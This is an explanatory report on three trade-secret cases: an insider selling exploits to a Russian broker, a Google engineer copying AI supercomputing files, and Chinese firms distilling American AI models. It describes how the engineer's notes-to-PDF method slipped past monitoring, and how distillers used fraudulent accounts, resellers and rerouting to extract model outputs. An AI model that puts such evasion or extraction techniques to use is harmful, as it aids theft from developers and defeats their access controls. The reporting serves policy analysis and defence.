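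The contracts generally required the buyer to make one payment after checking that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. The buyer also paid for updates, because exploit developers can sometimes find a way around a software maker's fix. In one contract, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. These terms protected Operation Zero from paying in full for a tool that soon stopped working. They also gave Williams a reason to keep his job, where he could get the updates.

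Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, but he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. This is probably because he was to be paid in stages. He may have received somewhat more, because the court papers give a figure only for the upfront payments. He moved the cryptocurrency through several accounts and an exchange that rarely asked customers who they were, then into his bank accounts in the United States and Australia.

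Trenchant had paid Williams more than $2.25 million over the same period. He, his wife and his brother told the court about depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors pointed to his spending, which included a Porsche and more than $715,000 on holidays.

### The investigation he supervised

In October 2024, the month of Williams's promotion, the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of the company's code. By then Williams had been dealing with Operation Zero for two and a half years. Trenchant confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling part of one of its products, and it opened an internal inquiry in which Williams oversaw the investigator. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had connected a device to the internet when it should have stayed offline.

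In February 2025 Williams told one of Trenchant's developers in a video call that the company was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He told the news site TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors accused Williams of standing by while a subordinate took the blame. It is unclear whether Williams deliberately directed suspicion at the developer.

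The FBI had started its own investigation in November 2024. Williams knew about it but agreed in June 2025 to sell an eighth tool for $500,000, and he delivered it days before a voluntary interview with the FBI on July 2. He told the agents that the thief was most likely someone with network access who had copied the code onto a phone or an external drive, which was how he had done it himself. At a second interview, on August 6, the agents confronted him with records of his cryptocurrency payments, copies of the contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

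Trenchant learned of the theft because its code had turned up with a broker. If Operation Zero had sold each tool to one discreet customer, the company might have taken much longer to notice. A government that stole model weights for its own use would have no reason to offer them for sale, so the owner could not count on a similar warning.

### The sentence and the $35 million loss

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 rather than the section on economic espionage. The charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (US Department of Justice, 2025), alleges that he intended the secrets to go to "a buyer based in the Russian Federation", but not that he meant to help the Russian government. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence that he meant to do so, and would have brought more serious charges if they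 had believed it.

On February 24, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. He also had to give up cryptocurrency, a house in Washington and 22 watches, some of them counterfeit.

The Justice Department put the company's loss at $35 million, more than eight times what the contracts promised Williams. The estimate appears to have come from Williams, who told the FBI that he thought two of the eight tools alone were worth that much. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, in addition to $1.3 million it had already imposed, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The companies' evidence of their losses is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the actual loss.

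The harm goes beyond lost sales. A government that obtains a rival's exploit can use it, protect its own devices against it, and search those devices for signs that the rival has broken in. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, AliKhan said Williams had acknowledged harming the intelligence communities of both the United States and Australia.

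### Where the tools went

Operation Zero's advertising is the most direct public evidence of a link to the Russian state. The company presents itself as a reseller whose customers include the Russian government. In its September 2023 post, it said it wanted exploits for a "non-NATO country", which it did not name. Williams signed his $2 million contract about two months later. If the country was Russia and the contract was for that customer, state money funded the largest sale. But a broker has an interest in boasting about government customers.

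US officials have gone further without publishing their evidence. In the US Department of Justice's release *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, an FBI official called the broker a "Russian Government supplier" and said that Williams had given Russian hackers an advantage. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said in the same release that the tools were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". The Treasury Department was more cautious. It alleged only that Operation Zero had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026).

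At least one tool seems to have also reached a South Korean broker. Williams admitted recognising that the broker had code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He then sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

Some of the stolen code may have been part of Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits. Google found that a suspected Russian espionage group had used Coruna against people in Ukraine and that a China-linked group later used it much more widely, according to TechNadu's *The Coruna iPhone Exploit Kit Used by Cybercriminals*. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays speculation that a Trenchant employee had sold it to the Russian government.

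Nobody has established this link between Williams and Russian spies. Prosecutors have never said which products his eight tools attacked, and Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built 'Coruna' iPhone Hacking Toolkit* points out that it remains unclear how Coruna leaked. Google first saw Coruna with a customer of a surveillance company, so the kit may have reached the Russian group by another route.

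The public evidence therefore supports only the lowest grade of state link, in which the state stood to benefit. A higher grade, in which the state paid for the tools, is quite likely given how the broker describes its business, but no published contract or payment connects the Russian government to any of the eight. There is also no sign that Russian officials directed Williams, who chose the buyer himself.

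Even the buyer may not have known the goods were stolen, because independent researchers also sell exploits they have found themselves, and "John Taylor" could have passed for one. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a study of middlemen in the trade, calls brokers and resellers "essential enablers and connectors" and describes their opacity as a gap in current policy. A broker like this lets an insider find a price and a buyer online without meeting a foreign official, and lets the foreign government get the product without recruiting anyone.

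### The first sanctions under a new law

On the day of the sentence, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The Treasury also used an older cyber sanctions order against the same three targets, along with four others. The four others included a second exploit broker and a man the US government suspects of belonging to Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals.

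The Act requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. It can also apply to people who gave the theft significant support, and to the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the president must choose at least five of twelve penalties for a company. For a person, the Act requires a property freeze and a US visa ban.

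The penalties froze any property that Operation Zero and the Emirati company had within US reach, and barred them from large American loans, foreign exchange dealings, bank transactions and American investment.

None of this required a trial, so the government could penalise a foreign buyer without a conviction, which prosecutors had failed to get against Jinhua and Pangang. The Act also gives officials substantial discretion to decide what counts as a "significant threat", according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use*. The Act's Senate sponsors mainly had China in mind, and in October 2026 the government also sanctioned former Google engineer Linwei Ding's company and its backers.

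The sanctions probably did much less damage to Operation Zero than the export ban did to Jinhua. Operation Zero needs no American equipment, and it paid Williams in cryptocurrency. Zelenyuk had also probably founded the Emirati company partly to get around earlier US sanctions on Russian bank accounts, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

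The sanctions are more likely to affect the people who deal with Operation Zero. Banks and companies elsewhere now risk sanctions if they do certain kinds of business with it. An American researcher can now break the law by selling it an exploit, even one that is entirely the researcher's own work. The company may lose some suppliers as a result, but probably not someone like Williams, who was already using a false name and committing a crime.

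## Google's AI supercomputing secrets and Linwei Ding, 2022–2026

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer setting himself up in business in China when he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the theft as "on behalf of the Chinese government". In August the judge acquitted him of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files. The theft convictions still stand, and both sides are appealing.

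### What the files described

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on the same calculation at once. The chips constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a badly scheduled task leaves expensive hardware idle. Ding's files described how Google deals with this problem, from the internal design of its chips to the software that runs a whole data centre. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of trade secret, which fall into three groups.

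| Subject | What the documents covered | What a rival would need to use them |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs, AI chips that Google designs itself | Internal specifications of the chip's main parts, the machines that hold the chips, and the software that makes them work together | Chip designers and a factory able to make advanced chips |
| GPUs, AI chips that Google buys from another company | Google's custom machines for them, and the software that divides work among them | A large supply of GPUs, which US export controls restrict |
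| The SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor | Specifications for Google's own chip on the card, and the card's software | A factory for the chip, and engineers to adapt the software |

According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. A Chinese start-up could not have made those chips soon, but it could have used the GPU documents earlier because it could build a cluster from other companies' chips.

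None of the seven categories covers model weights, training data or Google's training methods. The files would have helped someone build the infrastructure to train models, but they would still have had to train the models themselves.

### Copying through a notes app

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him access to confidential documents about those data centres. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this periodically from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

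Google logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox and used software to monitor data leaving its network. The indictment states that Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection but does not explain why. One likely reason is that a PDF made from a note carries none of the original file's labels or history, so software that checks for those would not flag it. The method would not have worked for a file as large as a model's weights.

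According to The Wire China, Ding's lawyers said he had made personal notes to help him remember his work, and that people in Silicon Valley commonly prepare to start a company before leaving their jobs. But the conversion to PDFs and the scale of the copying are hard to explain if he was only making notes for himself.

Published figures for the scale of the theft vary widely. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, which is consistent with the indictment's "more than 1,000" files. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, refers to "more than two thousand pages". Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that prosecutors counted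 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

These figures are consistent if the 1,255 documents are everything confidential that Ding uploaded and the 2,000 pages are the length of the 105 documents in the charges. Those 105 would then average a plausible 20 or so pages each, compared with 11 for the whole set, but no published account explicitly connects the 2,000 pages to them. If this reading is right, prosecutors treated about one document in twelve as a trade secret. Bloomberg Government also mentions "thousands" of copied documents, which is probably an error for thousands of pages.

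### Two companies in China

Ding began looking for jobs in China in May 2022, the month of his first upload, Bloomberg Government reported. By June 13, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi had offered to make him its chief technology officer. The young company was working on software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The offer included a salary of 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares.

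Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022, and from about December he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive introduced him to potential investors as its chief technology officer. He was still a Google employee, and his contract barred him from working for a competitor, but he never told Google about Rongshu.

By May 30, 2023, Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and was its chief executive. The company planned to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns tasks to the chips in a data centre. Ding had worked with Google's version. On May 30 he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. In November a company affiliated with MiraclePlus agreed to invest in Zhisuan in exchange for a 7 percent stake.

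Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology. That month he also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's platform. Prosecutors said the stolen files would let him skip much of the design work.

No public evidence shows that Ding built anything. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. Ding did gain an investor for a company he promoted on the strength of Google's technology, but it is unclear how much the files contributed, since he could also talk about his experience at Google.

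### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding because he resumed uploading files on December 2, 2023, sending them from China to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him on December 8. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information, and did not mention the files he had taken in 2022 and earlier in 2023.

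He then downloaded those older files from his cloud account to his own computer. The Justice Department says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so the download came after he signed the statement. On December 14, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

Around December 29 Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the first series of uploads, which had begun about nineteen months before. Google had a record of the transfers all that time, much as Twitter had a log of what Ahmad Abouammo looked up. If Google had learned of Ding's appearance in Beijing two weeks later, he would probably have left the country with the files.

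Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his office on three days when he was in China. Bloomberg Government identified the employee as one of Ding's former interns. Google has an alarm that goes off when an account connects from one place while its owner's badge opens a door in another. The false scans could therefore have exposed Ding if he was online in China at the time, but the indictment doesn't mention an alert.

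Google collected Ding's laptop and phone on January 4, 2024, and the FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight. The FBI then obtained a warrant for his cloud accounts, the first of which still held more than a thousand of Google's files.

### How a theft case became an espionage case

Prosecutors did not initially accuse Ding of helping the Chinese state. The original indictment, in March 2024, charged him with four counts of trade secret theft and none of espionage. In the Justice Department's announcement of his arrest, US Attorney Ismail Ramsey said that Ding had been secretly working "to enrich himself" and two companies in China.

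In February 2025 prosecutors replaced that indictment with one that had seven theft counts and seven espionage counts, a pair for each category of secret. The evidence it gives for a link to the Chinese government all dates from the last weeks of 2023:

- On November 17 Ding sent colleagues a slide presentation, which potential investors also received. It cited national policies in favour of AI, including a 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet.
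- In December he prepared an application to a government-sponsored "talent programme" in Shanghai. Such programmes offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level".
- An internal Zhisuan memo of December 14 set out plans to sell to government agencies, universities and other state-controlled bodies.

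At the trial, prosecutors also said that Ding had intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. They said he planned to assist one or both with an AI supercomputer and research on custom AI chips.

The slides are weak evidence, because a start-up looking for money will point out that its government favours its industry. The talent application is stronger, because in it Ding offered the state something and asked for support in return. The memo and the two entities are the strongest, because state bodies would have received the product itself, but they show only who Ding hoped would buy from him, not that any official knew about Google's files.

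At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage counts go to trial. The business news site PYMNTS reported that he found adequate evidence of intent to benefit government entities, and that the evidence included an internal memo about working with public universities and local governments. But in the same ruling he called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, Law360 reported.

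### The jury's verdict

The trial opened in San Francisco on January 12, 2026. Ding's lawyers argued mainly that the documents were not trade secrets, saying that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them and that Google labelled its confidential material inconsistently. One of the lawyers, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

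The figure of 160,000 seems to conflict with the indictment, which states that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work involved them. Both could be true if most of the widely available documents were among the roughly 1,150 that prosecutors did not charge as trade secrets. The law also requires only reasonable protection, so a company can share information with many employees without it losing trade secret status.

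Fondo argued that the government was relying on things Ding supposedly "intended to do" but "never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). On January 29, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation.

### The gap that undid the espionage counts

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. They argued, among other things, that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, a claim Chhabria rejected in June, Law360 reported. On June 29 Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had copied the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, which Ding was already forming with a business partner in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

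The espionage counts required proof that Ding had the necessary intent or knowledge at the time of the theft. The charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 17, 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state customers came from September to December 2023. At a hearing on the issue, Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had wanted in April from what he did in the autumn.

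Prosecutor Casey Boome responded that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. If so, the later documents only recorded a plan he already had. Another prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime as the uploads. By then Ding had written his talent application or was about to, so his intent and his conduct would have overlapped.

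Chhabria asked how a theft that Ding had completed in April could still be going on in December. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they "could have cured it with a few sentences" at the trial.

On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that he saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give officials the secrets. By late 2023 Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Judges seldom overrule a jury, because they may do so only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough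 evidence for one element of the crime, Miller reported.

Telling the jury that the December download was itself a theft would have closed the timing gap, but it might not have saved the case. Prosecutors would still have had to persuade Chhabria that selling a product to state bodies counts as intending to benefit them. In 2025 he thought a plan to make such sales was enough for a trial, but his wording in August 2026 suggests that he had become more doubtful. Two readings of the evidence that favoured the defence also reinforced each other, because a man who achieves nothing leaves little proof of what he was trying to achieve. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) similarly argues that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

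### A short sentence, then sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each theft count. Abouammo received 42 months and Peter Williams received 87, though both had sold what they took.

Reports of Ding's fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500, while Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, gives it as $25,000. One of them probably misplaced a zero. Miller writes for a specialist legal news service and published within hours of the hearing, which slightly favours the lower figure, but the amount remains uncertain. Both report restitution of nearly $190,000.

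On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus, under the law it had first used against Operation Zero. According to *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, two of the three are venture funds that MiraclePlus manages, and one of those funds owns the third. Rongshu, the company that had first offered Ding a job, was not among the five.

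The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft since January 5, 2023, when the sanctions law took effect. The law therefore does not cover Ding's uploads from 2022. MiraclePlus was sanctioned for providing financial or other support. The grounds IANS reported do not include a claim that MiraclePlus knew Ding had stolen anything.

*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, lists the same kinds of penalties for the MiraclePlus funds as Operation Zero had received. The sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, because a venture investor depends on banks and outside investors' money. They may also make Chinese investors warier of a founder who promises to reproduce a former employer's technology.

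China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and threatened unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for the government's appeal demanding, but the appeals court will decide afresh whether the evidence was sufficient, without deferring to Chhabria, and will read that evidence in the prosecution's favour. If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's verdict without another trial.

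### A state theft or a private one?

An acquittal does not prove that the Chinese government had no part in the theft. Ding spent almost five months in China while he was uploading the files, and American investigators could see little of what he did there. He could have handed over files on a USB stick without leaving a trace in his cloud account. His later plans also matched what China's government wanted, and the talent programme he applied to exists to attract people with his kind of knowledge.

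The evidence investigators found suggests that Ding was not working for the Chinese state when he copied the files. He stored the files he stole from Google in a Google account. No known payment, message or meeting connects him to an official before or during the copying. In Abouammo's case, by contrast, prosecutors could show a royal aide's emails and bank transfers. Ding was also applying to a public talent programme at the end of 2023 and looking for seed money from a start-up incubator, which would be odd if Chinese intelligence had recruited him in 2022.

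A simpler explanation for all this is that Ding stole for private gain. He wanted to run a company and become rich, and he took documents that would make him more useful than his own experience could. The government became a possible customer once he had a company. The Justice Department first described him in much the same way. In October 2026, after the acquittal, the State Department again said the theft was meant to benefit him and Chinese technology companies, according to IANS.

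The public evidence therefore supports at most the lowest grade of state link. The benefit to the state was only prospective, because nobody has shown that a state body received a file or a working product. The link is weaker than in the Micron case, where a state-owned company paid for the technology. The FDD brief's phrase "on behalf of the Chinese government" implies at least some arrangement with the state, but no public evidence supports one.

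China's policies may still have influenced Ding. A government that offers money and status to engineers who return with foreign know-how gives some of them a reason to steal, even if no official asks where the know-how came from. Theft encouraged in this way is hard to prosecute as espionage, and a company can lose secrets that are valuable to a foreign state without a spy approaching its staff.

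## Copying American models through their answers, 2024–2026

Linwei Ding's files described the machines Google uses to train AI models. Chinese AI companies have found a way to copy some abilities of the finished models without breaking into a network or recruiting an employee. According to American companies and officials, the Chinese companies have asked models such as Claude and GPT millions of questions since late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers. The US government thinks Beijing probably knew about the copying, but it has published no evidence that Beijing ordered or paid for it. How much the copying has helped Chinese AI is also disputed.

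### How one model learns from another

To distil a rival's model, a developer first needs a reasonably good model of its own. It gets one through pre-training, a first round of training on huge amounts of text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how the developer can then train its model on the stronger model's answers.

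Suppose the developer wants its model to be better at programming. It writes many tasks, such as bugs to fix, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce what the teacher wrote when given the same task.

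The teacher can also grade several attempts by the student at the same problem, and training then makes the student more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. Judging whether the student has correctly translated a large program into another programming language takes a powerful model, though checking a sum does not. Developers also use teachers to invent new tasks and to remove errors from existing training data.

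Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including ones the thief never thought to test. Distillation mainly transfers, imperfectly, the skills that the questions cover. The White House conceded in April 2026 that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). An outsider also learns less from each answer than the original model's owner could. The owner can train a new model on the probability the original gave to every possible next word, whereas a customer normally sees only the words in the answer.

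The distiller still has to pay for the chips and engineers that train the student, and needs new answers whenever a better teacher comes out. But it doesn't have to get past the defences around the weights, because the teacher's owner sends out the answers itself. This may make stealing the weights less tempting for a company that can accept a somewhat weaker copy.

### What the American companies reported

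In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use its models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article arguing for sanctions, recounts these events.

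The first detailed figures came a year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000, or about one percent, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

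Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, using internet addresses, other technical records and, in some cases, information from companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

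These details make it quite likely that Anthropic identified the right companies. The exact counts are less certain, because some of the traffic came through resellers that mixed it with unrelated customers' requests, and the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated the two. Its post also summarises the evidence without reproducing it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on the chips they need.

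In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused the technology company Alibaba of later running a larger campaign, using almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a single account would not have looked strange. Anthropic found the campaign and complained about it within weeks of its end, whereas Google took about nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads.

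OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 letter to a congressional committee. The company said it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies, according to Defense One (2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs automatically and had disguised their access by going through third parties. According to CNAS, Google documented a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not explicitly name who was behind it.

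### How much text that is

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation, estimated that the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in its February post contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or an average of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That average is plausible for long programming tasks but far too high for short questions.

CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek had used in the stage of R1's training where the model learned to imitate good answers. CNAS writes that the extracted text would be larger "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. That is an exaggeration, since an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large.

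If the exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek's came to between 1.4 and 4 billion tokens, less than R1's training set for that one stage, while MiniMax's came to well over 100 billion. Anthropic's figures therefore support a strong claim about MiniMax and a much weaker one about DeepSeek. However, they cover only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

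### How they got access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these companies could not open accounts in their own names. They used accounts with false details and resellers that sell access to customers the American companies have blocked. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

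Some requests also went through cloud providers that host American models, or through services that pass customers' requests on to several models. Each American company could then see only part of a campaign. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their questions and answers with the models' developers. This protects ordinary customers' secrets, but it also makes distillation harder for the developers to notice.

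Companies are wary of sharing what they know, partly because US competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. In April 2026 an analyst named Chan told the Associated Press that the government could help the companies coordinate (O'Brien).

### Washington's accusations

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation. He stated that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, but he named no company. He promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he also called distillation a "fragile" foundation for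 a model because better detection could cut off the supply of answers.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

The September 8, 2026, advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI goes much further, naming six companies and many of the models they allegedly used.

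| Company | Period, according to the agencies | What it was after | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Reasoning, and specialised skills such as legal work | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Programming, mathematics and training data | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Programming, customer service dialogue and image creation | Over 28.8 million, in spring 2026 |
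| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Programming and step-by-step reasoning | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Programming and carrying out tasks independently | None given |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | None given |

The agencies also describe systems that checked whether the answers had been tampered with and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. An American developer would have trouble seeing this from outside, so the agencies may have had sources inside China. If so, the advisory does more than repeat the companies' complaints, but readers cannot check this.

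Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek could not have used either for R1, which came out in January 2025, though it may have used them for later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without a false account because OpenAI had released the weights for public download. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details, but they don't refute its main accusation, for which the companies have given separate evidence.

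The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objected to altering answers because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse ones without knowing it.

### What Beijing knew

The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They did not name an official or ministry or give evidence in either place. The Next Web pointed out that the advisory was cautious on this point, though it was very specific about technique.

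Some news outlets have been less careful to distinguish actors in China from the Chinese state. Axios summarised the April memorandum as an accusation against "China-backed actors", although the memorandum's phrase "principally based in China" describes only where the actors are. The Washington Examiner, in its headline, accused China itself of spying.

CNAS offers some evidence of a closer link. It notes that the three campaigns in Anthropic's February post used similar methods and suggests that they were "possibly coordinated". But CNAS also describes a thriving commercial market in access to American models, and campaigns by three companies that bought from the same kind of reseller would look much alike.

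CNAS also cites a congressional finding that some resellers' traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom, two carriers with ties to the state. Chinese law requires them to cooperate with the security services, so the government could probably read the questions and answers. But the same carriers handle much of China's ordinary internet traffic, so using their networks isn't evidence that the government approves.

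Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. Any company that offers a chatbot in China has to satisfy the censors, so DeepSeek would have had reason to do this without instructions from the government.

The evidence that the Chinese state benefits is stronger. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and a statement by US officials that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations. Both concern what happened to the models after DeepSeek had trained them, so neither shows that the military asked DeepSeek to distil anything.

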